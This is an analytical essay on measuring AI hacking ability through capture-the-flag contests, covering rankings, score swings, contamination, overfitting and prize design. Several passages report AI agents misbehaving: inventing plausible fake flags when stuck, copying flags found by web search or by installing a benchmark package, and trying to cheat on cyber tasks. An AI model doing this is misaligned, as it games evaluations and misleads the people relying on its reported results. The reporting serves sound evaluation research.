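Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two contests on the Hack The Box platform, a week apart. AI vs. Humans set 20 tasks over 48 hours. Cyber Apocalypse, a large annual event, set 62 tasks over about five days. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report how the agents did:

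| Agent | AI vs. Humans, solved of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | did not enter | |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | did not enter | |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | did not enter | |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | did not enter | |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
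| Palisade's Aider | did not enter | | 3 | 2,953 |

The best agent, CAI, came 20th of the 403 teams that registered for AI vs. Humans, in the top 5%. But 245 of those teams solved nothing, and many of them probably never tried. Among the 158 that solved at least one task, 20th place is in the top 13%. The smaller group is the better comparison, although it still mixes beginners with professionals.

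When teams had solved the same number of tasks, the faster team ranked higher. The teams in 20th and 33rd place both solved 19 tasks, so every team between them did too, and speed alone decided those 14 places. Anthropic's entry, which seems to be the one listed as FCT, came 30th. The researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. (It adds that Claude would then have been the best AI entrant, which doesn't fit Palisade's table, where two other agents finished above 22nd.)

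Claude was fast partly because several copies of it worked on different tasks at once. Human teams divide up the work too, but most are small, and the average Cyber Apocalypse team had just over two registered players. The extra copies matter when estimating how quickly an attacker could work, since an attacker can run them too, but not when judging whether Claude is a better hacker than a given person.

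The maker of imperturbable spent 17 hours preparing it and CAI's makers spent about 500, but both agents solved 19 tasks. Palisade also solved 19, using Claude Code, an off-the-shelf product, with a prompt about solving CTF tasks. The tasks were too easy to separate the better agents, so preparation may still help. Palisade had aimed for a difficulty at which React&Plan, an agent it had built earlier, would solve about half the tasks. To make it easy for AI teams to take part, it used only tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) that an agent could complete on its own machine. The ranking therefore compares people and agents on tasks chosen partly to suit the agents.

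### Why the scores fell a week later

In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 of the 62 tasks and came 859th. This put it in the top 10.6% of the 8,129 registered teams, or the top 21.5% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one task.

The drop in CAI's success rate is too large for luck in the choice of tasks to explain, so the contests must have differed in some other way. If each contest's tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 76% to 99% in AI vs. Humans and about 22% to 45% in Cyber Apocalypse.

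For Palisade's agents, a large part of the difference was technical. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse tasks required an agent to interact with a remote machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. Its Claude Code entry solved 5 of 62 tasks, after solving 19 of 20 the week before. But the agent could have attempted about 21 of the 62 locally, and it solved at most five of those, or about a quarter. The local tasks must therefore also have been harder for it than the previous week's tasks.

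CAI's drop may have had more to do with how long it ran. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)*, report that they stopped it after three hours in both contests, when it was 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse. It had solved 20 tasks there and 19 in the other contest, but Cyber Apocalypse had three times as many tasks. Their company, Alias Robotics, makes CAI and so has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, CAI's 32% is a lower bound on what it could have solved in five days, and nobody knows how much more it would have solved.

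An evaluator who saw only AI vs. Humans would have concluded that agents could do nearly everything in a CTF. Palisade's entries in Cyber Apocalypse alone would have suggested that they could do almost nothing, even though the same models were available in both weeks.

### The one-hour estimate

Petrov and Volkov also used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need to complete it, at which AI succeeds half the time. They estimated it at about one hour. They could not use the AI vs. Humans results for this because the best agents solved nearly all the tasks.

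Hack The Box measures human time as the median time from when a participant first downloads a task's files or starts its server to when they submit the flag. This includes time spent eating, sleeping or working on something else, which makes tasks look longer and the AI look better. People who give up have no finishing time, and leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter and the AI look worse. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

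The result also depends on which people count as experts. Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation counting different shares of the top human teams as experts, and the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. If CAI did stop after three hours, that would have lowered the estimate.

The paper's abstract describes the agents as able to "reliably solve" challenges that take people an hour or less, but they fail half the time on challenges at the horizon itself. A fair summary would be that the horizon was about an hour, with wide uncertainty, for the agents and tasks of March 2025.

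### From the top 3% to zero

Anthropic entered Claude in five CTFs in 2025, in addition to the live network defence contests. The results varied too much for an average to be meaningful.

| Contest | Tasks solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF (March) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans (March) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | 0 | |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | 0 | |
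| Airbnb (June) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

picoCTF is aimed at high-school students, although its tasks run from beginner to expert level. PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier attract the best teams in the world. Claude went from the top 3% to solving nothing in about five weeks, and the main thing that had changed was the contest.

Claude's score of zero at PlaidCTF has the opposite problem to a score of 19 out of 20. About 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing, and the score cannot distinguish an agent that nearly solved several tasks from a team that never opened the files. The DEF CON talk abstract *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025) mentions that Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF when it was stuck.

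One hour into the Airbnb contest, an invitation-only event for technology companies, Claude had solved 13 tasks and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days. Agents tend to quickly finish the tasks they can do and then stall, while people keep solving more, so an agent's rank depends heavily on when it is measured.

This is a reason to be careful with the claims that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make for CAI. They write that it reached first place at several events in 2025. At one of these, an industrial control systems contest run by the security company Dragos, CAI led at around the seventh hour but finished sixth. They point out that they paused it after 24 of the 48 hours, but it had solved nothing since the 20th hour and had no high-confidence tasks left, so more time might not have helped. CAI joined another contest 51 days late, and they project from its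 pace so far that it would have reached the maximum score after about 80 hours. Claude's first hour at the Airbnb contest would have supported an equally optimistic projection.

### How much of a place belongs to the scaffold

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) describe a more controlled comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They held a 24-hour university contest with 17 new tasks and 95 participants, and gave the same tasks to four agent scaffolds, each with three different Claude models. The best combination cost $96 and scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams.

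That combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a proprietary scaffold, solved 12 tasks. In the scaffold that comes with the Cybench benchmark, the same model solved three. One reason was that the weaker scaffolds could not maintain a website session over several steps, which the web tasks required. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model, none of the four scaffolds solved more than three tasks. A good scaffold therefore made a large difference, but only when the model was good enough to use it.

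Second place slightly overstates the agent's performance, because it is the result of the best of 12 combinations. A developer who had to choose one in advance might have done worse. On the other hand, the agent had no help. When its developers gave it occasional hints on the five tasks it had failed, it solved two more, and its total of 5,700 points would have won. In one of these tasks, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a program's window on a machine without a display. A person then told it to read the program instead.

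The human teams weren't a purely human baseline. Tang and colleagues gave 41 of the participants an AI assistant and studied how they used it. They found that vague prompts often held the players back more than flaws in the model's reasoning did, so some teams had a capable model and got little out of it.

### Results since late 2025

The results of early 2025 came from models that are long out of date. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 gave the same tasks to human-only teams and to teams that used AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI side solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of the human side. Among the top 5% of each side, the ratio was only 1.69. Casual players probably account for much of the larger ratio, because they can join a human contest with little preparation but are less likely to build an agent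 for one.

The best human team solved all 36 tasks and the best AI team solved 32, but the best AI teams worked three to four times faster. The AI winner was CAI, which captured 41 of 45 flags in a field of 155 teams, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. The human side was probably bigger, since *Neurogrid CTF*, by diemoeve, who finished in that side's top four, reports 1,337 players. The best of a larger group is more likely to be exceptional, so comparing the two winners somewhat favours the humans.

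Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes how AI affected an easier contest a few months later, BSidesSF 2026, which set easy to medium tasks at a San Francisco security conference. Sixteen teams solved every task, whereas only the winning team had come close in 2025. The top ten teams had automated the whole process. The writer, who came fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimates that the same effort without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

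Veria Labs placed first of 688 teams. Shapira (2026) notes in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that it tied on score with the next 15 teams and won on the tie-break. Its system ran several models on each task in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. Include Security explains that speed decided the ties, so teams could improve their place by paying for more agents. The first-place finish is therefore good evidence that Veria Labs built a fast system, but no evidence that the system could solve anything the other 15 teams couldn't.

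Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had a designated agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. The strongest teams may have adopted agents first, so this doesn't show that agents put teams at the top. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, though people could also have used AI from their own accounts. The number of teams that solved every task rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, but Hack The Box had also changed the set of tasks.

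AI entrants have been slower to succeed in harder contests. In July 2026 an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a major contest in Seoul, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. According to its headline, AI can't yet surpass people. But the report credits the winners' success largely to how they combined several AI models, so the contest compared an AI entrant with people who also had AI. It is also hard to compare 18th place in a final with 20th in an open event, because weaker teams don't reach a final.

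The DEF CON qualifier of May 2026 allowed AI as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is an account from inside a joint Brazilian team of about 73 people, which solved 20 tasks and came 28th of 686. In one task, an agent made the solution possible by working out exactly when a server had sent a message, which two players had got wrong. In another, agents tried one decoding after another of a radio signal without success. The players had wrongly assumed from the task's story that the signal must contain student identities, and the agents searched under the same assumption.

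Human-led teams also took the top places in August's DEF CON final, an attack-and-defence contest. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, Blue Water, reports that the team scored 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. Strong teams now use AI routinely, so the result suggests that skilled people could still add something at the highest level in the summer of 2026, not that unaided people still beat AI. Even that contribution may not last, since newer models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network by December (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

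### Whether scoreboards still measure people

Many players think that open contests no longer measure human skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who regularly finished in the top ten of major contests until the end of 2025, argues that agents clear the easy and medium tasks in the first hour or so, and a team that refuses to use them falls behind before the hard tasks matter. The scoreboard then mostly reflects how well a team runs its agents and how much it can spend. The essay argues that the scoreboard isn't even a good measure of skill with AI, because anyone can download most of the software needed to run the agents.

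A common reply is that AI still can't solve the hardest tasks at events like DEF CON. According to the essay, though, few people ever see those tasks, because teams have to reach the finals through easier qualifiers. If agents decide the qualifiers, some of the people best able to solve the hard tasks won't get there. Another reply compares AI with chess engines, which have not killed chess, but chess players aren't allowed to use engines during competitive games.

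The best evidence for the players' complaint comes from RITSEC, a student-run contest that did ban AI. According to sylvie (2026), who led the task design, the organisers enforced the ban by setting some tasks that would take a good player 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time, then asking suspiciously fast teams to explain their solutions. The clearest sign of AI use was an invented flag that looked plausible but that nobody who had worked on the task would have submitted. Claude had also invented flags at PlaidCTF.

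The organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams. These included 28 of the 36 entrants from the top 50 on CTFtime, a website that ranks teams across contests. The organisers looked mainly at the top of the scoreboard, so the true number of cheats was probably higher. Some of the 28 may have been innocent, but only one of about 20 appeals succeeded. Two of the disqualified teams appeared to belong to AI developers, Anthropic and Z.ai. Anthropic responded by promising new safeguards against entering contests that forbid AI.

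If most of the leading "human" teams use AI even where the rules forbid it, a rank in an open contest compares one AI system with many others. An agent could improve from one year to the next and still fall in rank because its rivals had adopted the same models. Earlier human baselines were less affected by AI, but not free of it. At BSidesSF in 2025, the writer for Include Security saw ChatGPT open on almost half the players' screens, when it could solve only the easy tasks.

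Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, agrees that leaderboards increasingly measure spending, but blames the scoring. A task is either solved or unsolved, so once AI can solve nearly everything, the strong teams all reach the same maximum and only luck and money separate them. Debono's company, OtterSec, has committed $100,000 to contests that try a different approach. In one experiment, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots to beat the other teams' bots. Teams can always do better at such a task. Debono thinks the results reflected the effort each team made, but doesn't know how to extend the idea to subjects such as cryptography. Because players may use AI, this kind of scoring would still measure people and their AI together.

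Other organisers try to preserve a human baseline. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids all generative AI, including autocomplete. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division for teams without agents. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they used little AI. It gave no prizes for this, so nobody had much reason to lie, as sylvie notes. By contrast, AI Village's *HalCTF*, held at DEF CON in 2026, admitted only agents and supplied the AI models itself to stop richer teams from buying an advantage.

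HFCTF, an in-person Canadian contest, kept separate scoreboards in 2026 for players with and without AI. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) reports that twice as many people signed up to play without AI as with it. The two groups worked on largely the same tasks, which allows a better comparison than an open scoreboard does. But players chose their own group, so any gap between the scores would partly reflect differences between the people who prefer to use AI and those who don't.

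## Testing for fit to the contest and its tasks

Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 19 of 20 tasks in one contest and 5 of 62 in the next. People often call a drop like this overfitting, a word that covers at least four problems with different causes. A test that detects one can easily miss the others.

| Problem | What has happened | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Developers tried many versions on the same tasks and kept whatever scored best | Run the final version on new tasks of the same kind, alongside less heavily tuned systems |
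| Contamination | The model met the tasks or their solutions in training, or looked them up during the run | Ask for the answers without supplying the material needed to work them out, and read the logs |
| Tuning to the scoring rules | The entrant does things that earn points but have little other value | Rescore the same submissions under another reasonable rule |
| Skill that does not transfer | The entrant has the skill, but real work differs from the tasks | Test the entrant in conditions closer to real work |

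Tuning to the scoring rules is the easiest kind of fit to check, because nobody has to rerun anything. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, wrong patches lowered a team's score very little. If each had taken off a full point, Shellphish would have moved from fifth to fourth, past All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, whose system submitted about 46 wrong patches. The other places would have stayed the same, so lightly penalised guessing had little effect on the ranking.

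### How repeated tuning inflates a score

Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a contest of 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score will be 50%, but the best will be about 66%. With 10,000 questions, the best would be only about 51.6%.

Developers normally adjust their systems instead of guessing, but the effect is similar. When they keep a change because it raised the score, part of the gain may be luck. A hidden test shows how much was luck, because nobody could choose changes by their scores on it. Limiting the number of submissions gives developers fewer chances to select lucky changes.

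Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for both without knowing which part each question belongs to. They see only their public scores until the end, when the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests. If contestants had overfitted, their public scores should have been clearly higher than their private scores.

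The researchers found little overfitting in most of the 34 contests they examined most closely, which were scored by simple accuracy and drew up to about 35,000 submissions each. In most of these contests, the average gap between public and private scores was under two percentage points, and the private score was as likely to be higher as the public one. Five contests had bigger gaps. One had not divided its questions randomly, and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had only 90 examples in its public test, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically below one percentage point.

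Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe how they rebuilt the ImageNet test set, on which models did worse. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, and accuracy there fell by 3% to 15%. They divided each drop into three parts:

drop in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how much tuning inflated the original score. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error comes from luck in the choice of images, and with 10,000 images it is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point.

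Results for a single model can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from a decade of research. The later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most accuracy on the new images if tuning had caused the drop. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the best models lost the fewest percentage points. The researchers also recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the new images, which suggests that the distribution gap was the main cause.

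The stable order is better evidence than the size of the drops, because a model near 100% accuracy has fewer points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model lost fewer points than an old one, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the old model's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%.

These results surprised many people in the field. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of contests, concludes from them that overfitting was not the main issue.

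### When only some entrants can tune

More recent work suggests that tuning on the final test does most harm when only some entrants can do it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and deliberately broke the usual rule by choosing each model's settings according to its final test score. This raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. Only 2 of 40 models changed rank when every model in a comparison was tuned this way, and the winners stayed the same, but 18 of the 40 moved up when they were tuned this way and their rivals were not.

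Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 random settings at a time and did not use earlier results to choose later settings. People who build hacking agents can read the logs of a failed attempt and rewrite the prompt to fix what went wrong, which fits a system to particular tasks much more effectively.

Chatbot Arena, a well-known leaderboard, ranks models by asking members of the public to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard gave a few companies an advantage by letting them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

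To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, but a company that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from it. The researchers also increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test closely resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the findings, but the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

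Security contests are more vulnerable to selection of this kind than Kaggle because they are so small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as protection against adaptive overfitting. Cybench has about 40 tasks, and the AI Cyber Challenge had 63 known flaws. Imagine ten identical agents that each have an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks. They would solve ten on average, but the best of them would typically solve about 13. (In practice the gain would be smaller, because some tasks are easy for every agent and others are too hard for all of them.)

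Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the reuse of tests makes results more reliable. Their evidence comes from contests in which contestants knew that a hidden test would decide the prize, so they had good reason not to optimise for the public score. A company that advertises its score on a public benchmark has no such reason. The case for hidden tasks and limited submissions remains strong for small security tests.

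### Answers the model has already met

A model can also do well on a test because it has memorized the answers. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this on Boss of the SOC, a public contest in which players investigate attacks on a fictional company by searching its logs. They gave the models the questions without the logs or any tools.

| Model | With logs and tools | Questions only |
|---|---|---|
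| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

A model that gets half the points without any evidence was probably trained on the answers, although some may be guessable. Fable's 88.4% is better evidence of investigative skill than GPT-5.5's 81.0%, unless Fable had also memorised the answers but was less likely to give them without evidence. Even for the other models, the full score may not overstate skill by much, since a model that has memorised an answer might also have been able to find it from the evidence.

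The same check works for flags. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which may mean that it remembered the flags or that the tasks were very easy.

Another approach is to compare old tasks with new ones. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two scaffolds. The 180 old tasks came from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and the new ones came from five live contests in 2025. All the agents shared one team account, and a program forwarded only the first correct flag for each task to the contest, so the experiment barely affected the scoreboard. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones.

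Memorised solutions may explain some of this gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues could judge difficulty only by the rough weight that the CTFtime website gives each contest. The weights were broadly similar, but the researchers accept that they can't separate the two causes.

They also point out that the three models finished in the same order on old and live tasks, as Recht's image models mostly did. This is much weaker evidence than Recht's. The percentages imply about 176 live tasks, on which the three models had 26, 22 and 18 successes across both scaffolds. With only three models, a random order would match one time in six.

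In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told the agents not to use any prior knowledge of the task. Successes on the old tasks fell from 49 in 360 attempts to 35. The drop fits the idea that the agents had been remembering solutions, but it is small enough to be chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged them from using ordinary security knowledge.

### Looking up the answer

The evidence of cheating during a test is much clearer because it appears in the logs. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their scaffolds a web search tool, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

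*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company dreadnode, examined the problem on Cybench. The researchers gave 22 models web access, ran them on 23 tasks of medium difficulty under three sets of instructions, and checked every log for cheating. The next table gives the results, with some percentages calculated from their counts.

| Instruction about cheating | Passed | Passed without cheating | Tried to cheat |
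|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap in the first row to cheating. But the 26.1% underestimates the models' ability, because they often cheated on tasks they could have solved honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks when it had no instruction about cheating, only eight of them honestly. When told to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. The models' honest success rate was therefore about 35%, and cheating inflated the score by roughly six points. Even the 35% could include memorised solutions, which leave no trace in a log.

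NIST had earlier found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs, a figure it described as a lower bound. For Kouremetis and colleagues, 15% of attempts without an instruction discouraging cheating (78 of 506) ended in a pass that involved cheating. Their models were also newer and had search tools designed for the purpose. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute more recently found that all five models it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks.

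Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. Kouremetis and colleagues object that this figure came from raw results, without a check of the logs. Their objection is fair, but Cybench is still close to its ceiling. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, five models scored between 85% and 95%. Cybench has only 39 tasks, each worth 2.6 percentage points, so it can hardly distinguish between most of these models.

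### The same model in another setting

A score can also change greatly when the model and tasks stay the same. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench again after OpenAI verified their account, and its score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Its score on Boss of the SOC fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Other things may have changed between the runs, so the researchers don't attribute the whole difference to verification. In the CTFusion experiment, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the live tasks in one scaffold and 5.1% in the other.

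Some of the largest differences are between research groups. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.4% on Cybench in one study but passed only 10 of 23 tasks in the other, even when told to solve them legitimately. The first study allowed $2.10 per attempt, and the model averaged about 145 tool calls. The second stopped every attempt after 30 minutes, which may have cut off a model that works by trying many things. The leading models also changed order. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 18 percentage points in the first study, but in the second, with both told to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 17 and Opus passed 20. The comparison isn't exact because the second study used only the medium tasks.

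All of this can mislead someone relying on the score, much as ordinary overfitting would, if the eventual user has different tools, limits or permissions from the contestants.

### Whether agents have "solved" flag contests

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who make the agent CAI, argue that task-by-task CTFs have become speed tests that favour machines able to work in parallel and around the clock. They add that agents built to capture flags may handle known types of flaw well but fail easily on anything new. They call the results "meaningless as a proxy for genuine security capability" and want attack-and-defence contests instead.

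They have a commercial interest in saying so. Their paper promotes CAI and the company's own model, and the claim that machines have "solved" a format helps advertise the machine that did it. The company also publishes a benchmark that includes attack-and-defence contests.

CAI's own results support only part of the argument. It captured nearly all the flags at NeuroGrid and 32 of 34 in the Dragos contest. Both contests used new tasks, so CAI's makers couldn't have tuned it on them, and it probably hadn't memorised the solutions. CAI evidently has real skill at CTF tasks. But "solved" is too strong, because it captured 30 of 77 flags in its three hours at Cyber Apocalypse and missed more than a quarter of the points in another contest.

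Skill at contest tasks may not transfer to real security work, and one of the Dragos tasks shows why. Players had to find a flag in a program without running it, and the task came with a hint about "string theory". CAI took the hint literally, listed all the readable text in the file, searched it for the word "flag" and had the answer in under seven minutes. A good human player would have done the same. But a suspicious program on a company's computer doesn't come with a hint, and nothing in it is labelled as the answer.

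Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, at the same company, found low success rates in attack-and-defence contests. This doesn't show that CTF skill fails to transfer, because a harder test lowers everyone's score, even when their skills do transfer. A more useful test is whether the agents that do best in one format also do best in the other. In CyberArena, three models that had tied on undefended targets were no longer tied once someone was defending, so the CTF result had missed a substantial difference between them.

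The same question arises for fuzzers and other older tools. Researchers can test these tools on the small programs from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which contain planted flaws. If a tool does better on those programs after months of tuning, it may have become better at finding flaws in general, or only the kind that organisers plant. To find out, its makers would have to run the old and new versions on ordinary software with flaws that nobody planted.

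### A procedure for checking a score

An evaluator with access to the system can check for most of these problems in four steps, reading the logs for cheating at each one.

1. **Use fresh tasks.** They should be newer than both the model's training data and the last change to its scaffold. Run an older system on the old and new tasks too. If both systems do worse on the new ones, the tasks are probably harder. If only the system under test does worse, it was probably fitted to the old tasks or had seen them. Small samples are a problem here, because a fall from 24 of 40 old tasks to 16 of 40 new ones is within the range of chance.
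2. **Change the surface details.** Give each old task a new story, new file names and a new flag, but leave the flaw alone. This needs fewer tasks because each one serves as its own comparison. If eight of the 24 solved tasks now fail and none of the other 16 succeeds, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The evaluator has to rerun all 40, because an agent with erratic results would fail some of its earlier successes anyway.
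3. **Remove the hints.** Take away the task's category, its description, the supplied fuzzing harness or the list of changed code, one at a time. If the score falls, the system depends on that help, and the evaluator should ask whether its users will be able to provide it.
4. **Move to a second environment.** Change the scaffold, the time limit or the format of the logs, preferably to whatever the intended user has. If the order of two systems reverses, the original ranking is no basis for choosing between them in the new setting.

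## How prizes affect who enters and what they build

Rerunning a system on fresh tasks shows how good it is, but not whether its makers would have built something more useful without a prize, or whether a better system exists whose makers never entered. Both questions arise for the AI Cyber Challenge, for which DARPA (2024) announced $29.5 million in prizes. Much of the relevant economics began as research on how firms should pay their staff.

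### Effort and risk

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed a contest between two people whose pay depends only on which of them produces more. Each person's output is the sum of their effort and their luck. Each keeps adding effort until

cost of a little more effort = (first prize − second prize) × resulting rise in the chance of winning

Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes. The general level of the prizes affects only whether people enter.

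The prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge gave teams more reason to make sure of reaching the final than to come first in it. In the semifinal, the top seven of nearly 40 systems earned their teams $2 million each, and the eighth earned none of that money. In the final, according to DARPA, the top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. If an extra month of work raised a team's chance of moving up one place by five percentage points, that month would be worth $100,000 to a team that would otherwise finish eighth in the semifinal, before counting the chance to compete for the later prizes. It would be worth $50,000 to a team that would otherwise finish second in the final.

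Entrants usually put in less effort when they have more rivals. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models a contest to find the innovation most valuable to a sponsor, and concludes that the sponsor should limit entry. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) finds that in many cases a sponsor does best to invite just two suppliers, have them bid for the size of their prize, and handicap the stronger one. This advice is for sponsors buying an innovation. An evaluator who invited only two entrants would learn little about what anyone else could build, and a handicap would distort the ranking.

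The builders of a cyber reasoning system can choose how much risk to take, unlike the contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model. Imagine a contest with one prize and seven entrants, six of which always score 50. If the seventh also scores 50 and the judges break ties by lot, it wins 14% of the time. If its builders instead choose an untested design that scores 80 one time in five and 42.5 otherwise, its average is still 50, but it wins 20% of the time. Against a single rival, the same gamble would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 20%, so it makes sense only in a larger field.

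*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) showed that when contestants in a tournament can choose their risk, they take too much risk and make too little effort. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar theory in a laboratory, where people chose how to spread their possible scores around a fixed average. They took bigger gambles when more of the money went to the top places and when more people competed for the same number of prizes.

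Sponsors sometimes want entrants to take risks. In a field experiment with a life sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) found that a single prize produced more novel ideas than the same money divided among the ten best entries. But a win in a crowded contest with one prize is better evidence of what is possible than of how a system usually performs. The AI Cyber Challenge final paid three of its seven teams, which should have encouraged less risk-taking than a single prize of $8.5 million.

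### How much of a winning score is luck

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two equally able contestants make the same effort, so the result is "purely random". The best score still rises with the number of contestants, as it does when one developer tries many versions of a system. If all the contestants are equally able and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of seven will on average score 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 40 about 2.2, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

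Real entrants differ in ability, so an evaluator has to estimate how much of a high score to discount. The standard correction is

expected ability = mean score + reliability × (score − mean score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in ability. It ranges from 0, where the variation is all luck and the best estimate for every entrant is the mean, to 1, where scores contain no luck and need no correction.

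Suppose scores have a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.5. The winner of a seven-entrant contest would typically score about 127, and the best estimate of its ability is 113.5. The winner among 100 entrants would typically score about 150, and the best estimate is 125. The evaluator should therefore subtract 25 points from the winner's score in the larger contest, nearly twice as many as in the smaller one. The runner-up among 100 would typically score about 143. Given those two scores, the chance that the winner is really the better system is only about 60%.

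The AI Cyber Challenge finalists averaged 175 points. If the scores had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for it would move each one halfway to that average, taking Team Atlanta from 392.8 to 284 and Trail of Bits from 219.4 to 197. Team Atlanta would keep a large lead, and the correction never changes the order of entrants whose scores are equally reliable. The 0.5 is illustrative, because the final ran once and nobody measured its reliability. Organisers sometimes estimate reliability by splitting the tasks randomly into two halves and comparing the scores. That would overestimate it here, because a system that crashed halfway through the final would do badly on both halves.

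### Rewarded work and valued work

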